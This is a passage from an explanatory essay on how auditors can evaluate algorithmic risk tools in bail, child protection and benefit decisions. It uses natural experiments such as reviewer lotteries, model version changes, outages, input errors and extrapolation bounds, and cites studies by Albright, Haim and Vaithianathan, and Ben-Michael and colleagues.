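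The auditor can do better by comparing reviewers, if cases are assigned to them at random. Suppose a model recommends detention for 3,000 people a year and a lottery splits them equally between two reviewers. One releases 150 of 1,500 and the other releases 30. If 36 of the 150 and 6 of the 30 commit misconduct, the 120 extra releases led to 30 more cases of misconduct, a rate of 25 percent. The auditor can check that rate against the model's forecasts as with two judges, under the same monotonicity assumption. But the reviewers' release rates differ by only 8 percentage points, so an estimate of the effect on employment would have a standard error of about 23 points. Rare overrides are therefore more useful for checking a model's forecasts than for measuring the effects of its decisions on people.

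Overrides make a cutoff less sharp, but an auditor can still use it. As with an overridden lottery, the auditor divides the jump in employment at the cutoff by the jump in release rates. This requires a record of what the model recommended, so Narita and Yata urge agencies to save the recommendation even when a person overrules it.

An agency also has to record what its staff did with a score. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a dropout risk category for each student in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state didn't tell schools how to respond and didn't systematically record what they did. Comparing students on either side of the threshold between two categories might show whether the label affected graduation, but it couldn't show which kind of help, if any, made the difference.

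### New versions and new vendors

When an agency replaces a model, some people get a different decision because of the date on which their case came up. The auditor can find them by running both versions on every file. Suppose there are 800 defendants a year whom the old version would detain and the new one would release. If the change comes at midyear, about 400 of them go to jail and about 400 go free. A year later, 30 percent of the first group and 39 percent of the second have jobs. Among defendants whom both versions treat alike, employment slips from 46 to 45 percent over the same period:

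effect of release = (39 − 30) − (45 − 46) = 10 percentage points

The margin of error is about 7 points. This is the same difference-in-differences calculation used for planned rollouts, but it compares groups of cases instead of groups of offices. It also measures the effect of the decision itself, because the auditor has identified exactly the people whose decision changed.

To compare how the old and new versions decide the same cases, the auditor needs a working copy of the old version and old files that contain everything the new version reads. A new vendor often asks for information that the old files lack, so nobody can say what its model would have decided last year. Agencies also tend to replace a model for a reason. If the old model was doing increasingly badly with one group of people, that group's results were already diverging from everyone else's before the change.

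Several things may also change on the same day. Albright describes Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed release recommendations from its risk tool. Release rates fell by half, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes.

Albright's work on bail in Kentucky shows how to deal with such overlaps. Judges there already had access to each defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Lenient decisions for these defendants then rose by 50 percent relative to high-risk defendants.

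To study marginal cases, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk, before and after the policy took effect in June 2011. The later comparison alone would have been misleading, because other relevant factors also changed at the cutoff. Those factors had changed there before the policy too, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in lenient decisions from the later one. If, for example, lenient decisions had been 5 percentage points more common just below the cutoff before the policy and 20 points more common afterward, the policy would account for 15 points. Albright estimated that the policy made lenient decisions about 40 percent more common in marginal cases.

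The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright measured this at the other cutoff, between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. Albright inferred that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowered the estimate to the 30 to 40 percent already mentioned. As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors, since judges learned nothing new from the level in those cases. Lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

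This evidence is persuasive because Albright used a separate comparison to address each main doubt. The study was possible only because court reports contained enough detail to reconstruct every defendant's score. It measured how judges responded, but an auditor of a fully automated system could apply the same subtraction to defendants' later outcomes whenever a new version moves a cutoff.

### Gaps and mistakes that nobody intended

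In December 2021, a large county in the western United States began showing child protection teams a score for each child's risk of removal from home. Because of a technical limit in the software, only teams that met in the morning could see it. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this accident to study how the score affected decisions about which reports to follow up.

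They conclude that it made teams somewhat less likely to follow up on low-risk reports, and that the effect faded over time. In their analysis with the most controls, follow-up fell by about 9 percentage points for reports scored as low or medium risk and by 2 to 4 points for the others.

The evidence is weaker than the setting suggests, partly because different people call a child abuse hotline at different times of day, so the two sessions did not get the same mix of reports. The average score was 11 in both, but 18 percent of afternoon reports were in the highest risk category, compared with 16 percent of morning ones. More worryingly, among 12,243 reports after the tool arrived, morning teams followed up 48 percent and afternoon teams only 37 percent. That gap is in the opposite direction from the estimated effect, which comes from a smaller sample of 6,845 reports.

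Haim and Vaithianathan describe their design as a difference-in-differences, which would subtract any gap between morning and afternoon sessions that existed before the tool arrived. But they also report that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the sessions apart in that earlier period, so they couldn't measure that gap, and even the direction of the effect remains uncertain. The randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, which studied a similar tool, did not depend on the time of day.

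The county's tool also displayed a colored risk category, so Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports on either side of each line between categories. Most comparisons showed no change. Moving from "high" to "very high" made follow-up and formal investigation more likely, while moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly made follow-up less likely. They tested two outcomes at each of four lines, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance.

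Auditors may also be able to use ordinary outages to compare human decisions with the model's. Suppose a benefit agency's model fails for two days and caseworkers decide 800 claims by hand. If tribunals overturn 14 percent of those decisions, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to detect a large difference from the model's results on neighboring days. But systems often fail when they are busiest, and a sudden rush of applications may include unusual claims.

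Mistakes in a model's inputs can help an auditor in the same way. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used errors in calculating sentencing guidelines. Some judges received a recommendation that was too high or too low, and this affected the sentence. An agency that discovers a data error should therefore keep both the faulty and the corrected inputs. The auditor still has to check who was affected, because errors may be more common in long or complicated files.

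### From no overlap to a usable range

None of these comparisons may reach the cases an auditor cares about most. The auditor is then left with worst-case bounds, unless it is reasonable to assume, as in the lending simulation, that similar cases have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, showed how to use such an assumption to evaluate a rule the agency has never tried. The auditor estimates the result in the usual way for cases where the old rule left some chance of the new decision, then adds a range for the rest:

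lowest possible average at x = highest value of (average at x′ − L × distance from x to x′)

highest possible average at x = lowest value of (average at x′ + L × distance from x to x′)

Here x is a kind of case with no recorded outcomes, x′ stands for each kind that has them, and L is the most that the average outcome can change per unit of distance. The limit applies to averages, because two similar individuals may behave quite differently.

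In the earlier court example, the model releases the safest 70 percent of defendants, and 16 percent of those released commit misconduct. We now assume that the rate rises to 25 percent among people right at the cutoff. The table shows how the worst-case range narrows when we limit how much the rate can change from one percentile of the risk ranking to the next.

| Largest change per percentile | Average risk of all defendants |
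|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 14.3 to 23.2 percent |
| 2 percentage points | 12.8 to 27.7 percent |
| 3 percentage points | 12.2 to 31.8 percent |
| No limit | 11.2 to 41.2 percent |

If the auditor also assumes that risk doesn't fall beyond the cutoff, the lower end rises to 18.7 percent in every row.

Khan and colleagues recommend trying several limits, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. Here, an auditor could conclude that the average risk is below 25 percent with a limit of 1 point, but not with a limit of 2. If misconduct rises by about 0.6 points per percentile just below the cutoff, a limit of 1 point looks plausible, but the auditor can't tell from the records whether risk climbs faster among people the court never releases.

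Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, applied this reasoning to the risk assessment in Dane County. The assessment adds up points for factors such as a violent charge or earlier convictions, and includes a warning of possible violent crime when the total reaches 4. The trial there randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, but not whether it included the warning. Every assessment with 4 points had one, so the trial couldn't directly show what would happen if the threshold were higher.

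The researchers first estimated how showing the assessment affected violent crime at each total. The effect hardly varied below 4 points, where there was no warning. They set the limit at three times the largest difference in effect between neighboring totals, or 4.7 percentage points per step. Under that limit, and apart from chance, the effect of dropping the warning for people with 4 points could differ from the known effect at 3 points by at most 4.7 percentage points, and for people with 5 points by at most 9.4.

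The same method gave essentially no information about extending the warning to people with lower totals. Among people who did get a warning, the effect jumped between totals of 5 and 6, and the limit came out at 130 percentage points per step. An effect on the rate of violent crime can't exceed 100 percentage points in either direction, so that limit was too loose to be useful.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the threshold with the best result in the worst case. If a violent crime is considered 1 to 11 times as bad as a warning, that threshold is 6 points, which would eliminate 95 percent of warnings. If a violent crime is given more weight, the method keeps the present threshold. The range therefore supports a more lenient rule only for someone who gives violent crime a fairly low weight relative to a warning. The calculation also uses 80 percent confidence, which is less strict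 than usual. For the separate recommendation on cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

An auditor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without assuming smoothness, because any possible values of the missing outcomes would give the same answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers whether another rule could make fewer mistakes for each of two groups without widening the gap in their release rates. The auditor can calculate release rates without knowing any outcomes, and may be able to tell from incomplete records which rule makes fewer mistakes.

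Suppose judges once released 90 of 100 defendants with a certain kind of file, and 18 of those 90 committed misconduct. We don't know what the other 10 would have done, so between 18 and 28 of the 100 would have committed misconduct if released. A model that detains all 100 is wrong about at least 72 of them, while a rule that releases them all is wrong about at most 28. If the same holds for an equal share of each group, releasing them improves accuracy for both groups and leaves the gap unchanged. When the records rule out the possibility that the current rule is among the best available, the paper constructs an alternative that is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

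This example works because judges had released most of these people. If the model had produced all the records and detained everyone with such a file, nobody could show that detaining them was a mistake. An auditor could then prove only that the model was too lenient, for instance if more than half of some group it released committed misconduct. For other measures of accuracy and fairness, the paper assumes overlap, meaning that people with the same file sometimes receive different decisions, which doesn't happen with a deterministic model. It also assumes that people with missing outcomes resemble those with the same file whose outcomes are on record.

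### What each source covers and requires

| Source of evidence | Cases it covers | Records needed | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on one score | People close to the cutoff | Score at the time of decision, the cutoff, and outcomes on both sides | People shift their scores, or something else changes at the same line |
| Boundary of a rule with many inputs | People whose decision a small change of inputs would reverse | Every input and a copy of the rule that the auditor can run | The rule is secret, or its inputs take only a few values |
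| Human overrides | People on whom reviewers disagree | Recommendation, final decision, reviewer, and how the case reached the reviewer | Reviewers act on facts missing from the file |
| New version or vendor | People whom the two versions treat differently | Both versions, the inputs for each, and the exact date of the change | Laws, forms or applicants change at the same time |
| Mistakes in the inputs | People whose decision the mistake changed | Faulty and corrected inputs, and the decision | Mistakes are more common in certain kinds of file |
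| Gap in availability | People whose decision changed because the model was missing | Reliable times, and whether staff saw the model's output | Different cases arrive during the gap |
| Smoothness assumption, with no variation | Cases beyond the reach of the other sources, as a range | Inputs, outcomes for neighboring cases, and the limits tried | Outcomes change faster than the limit allows |
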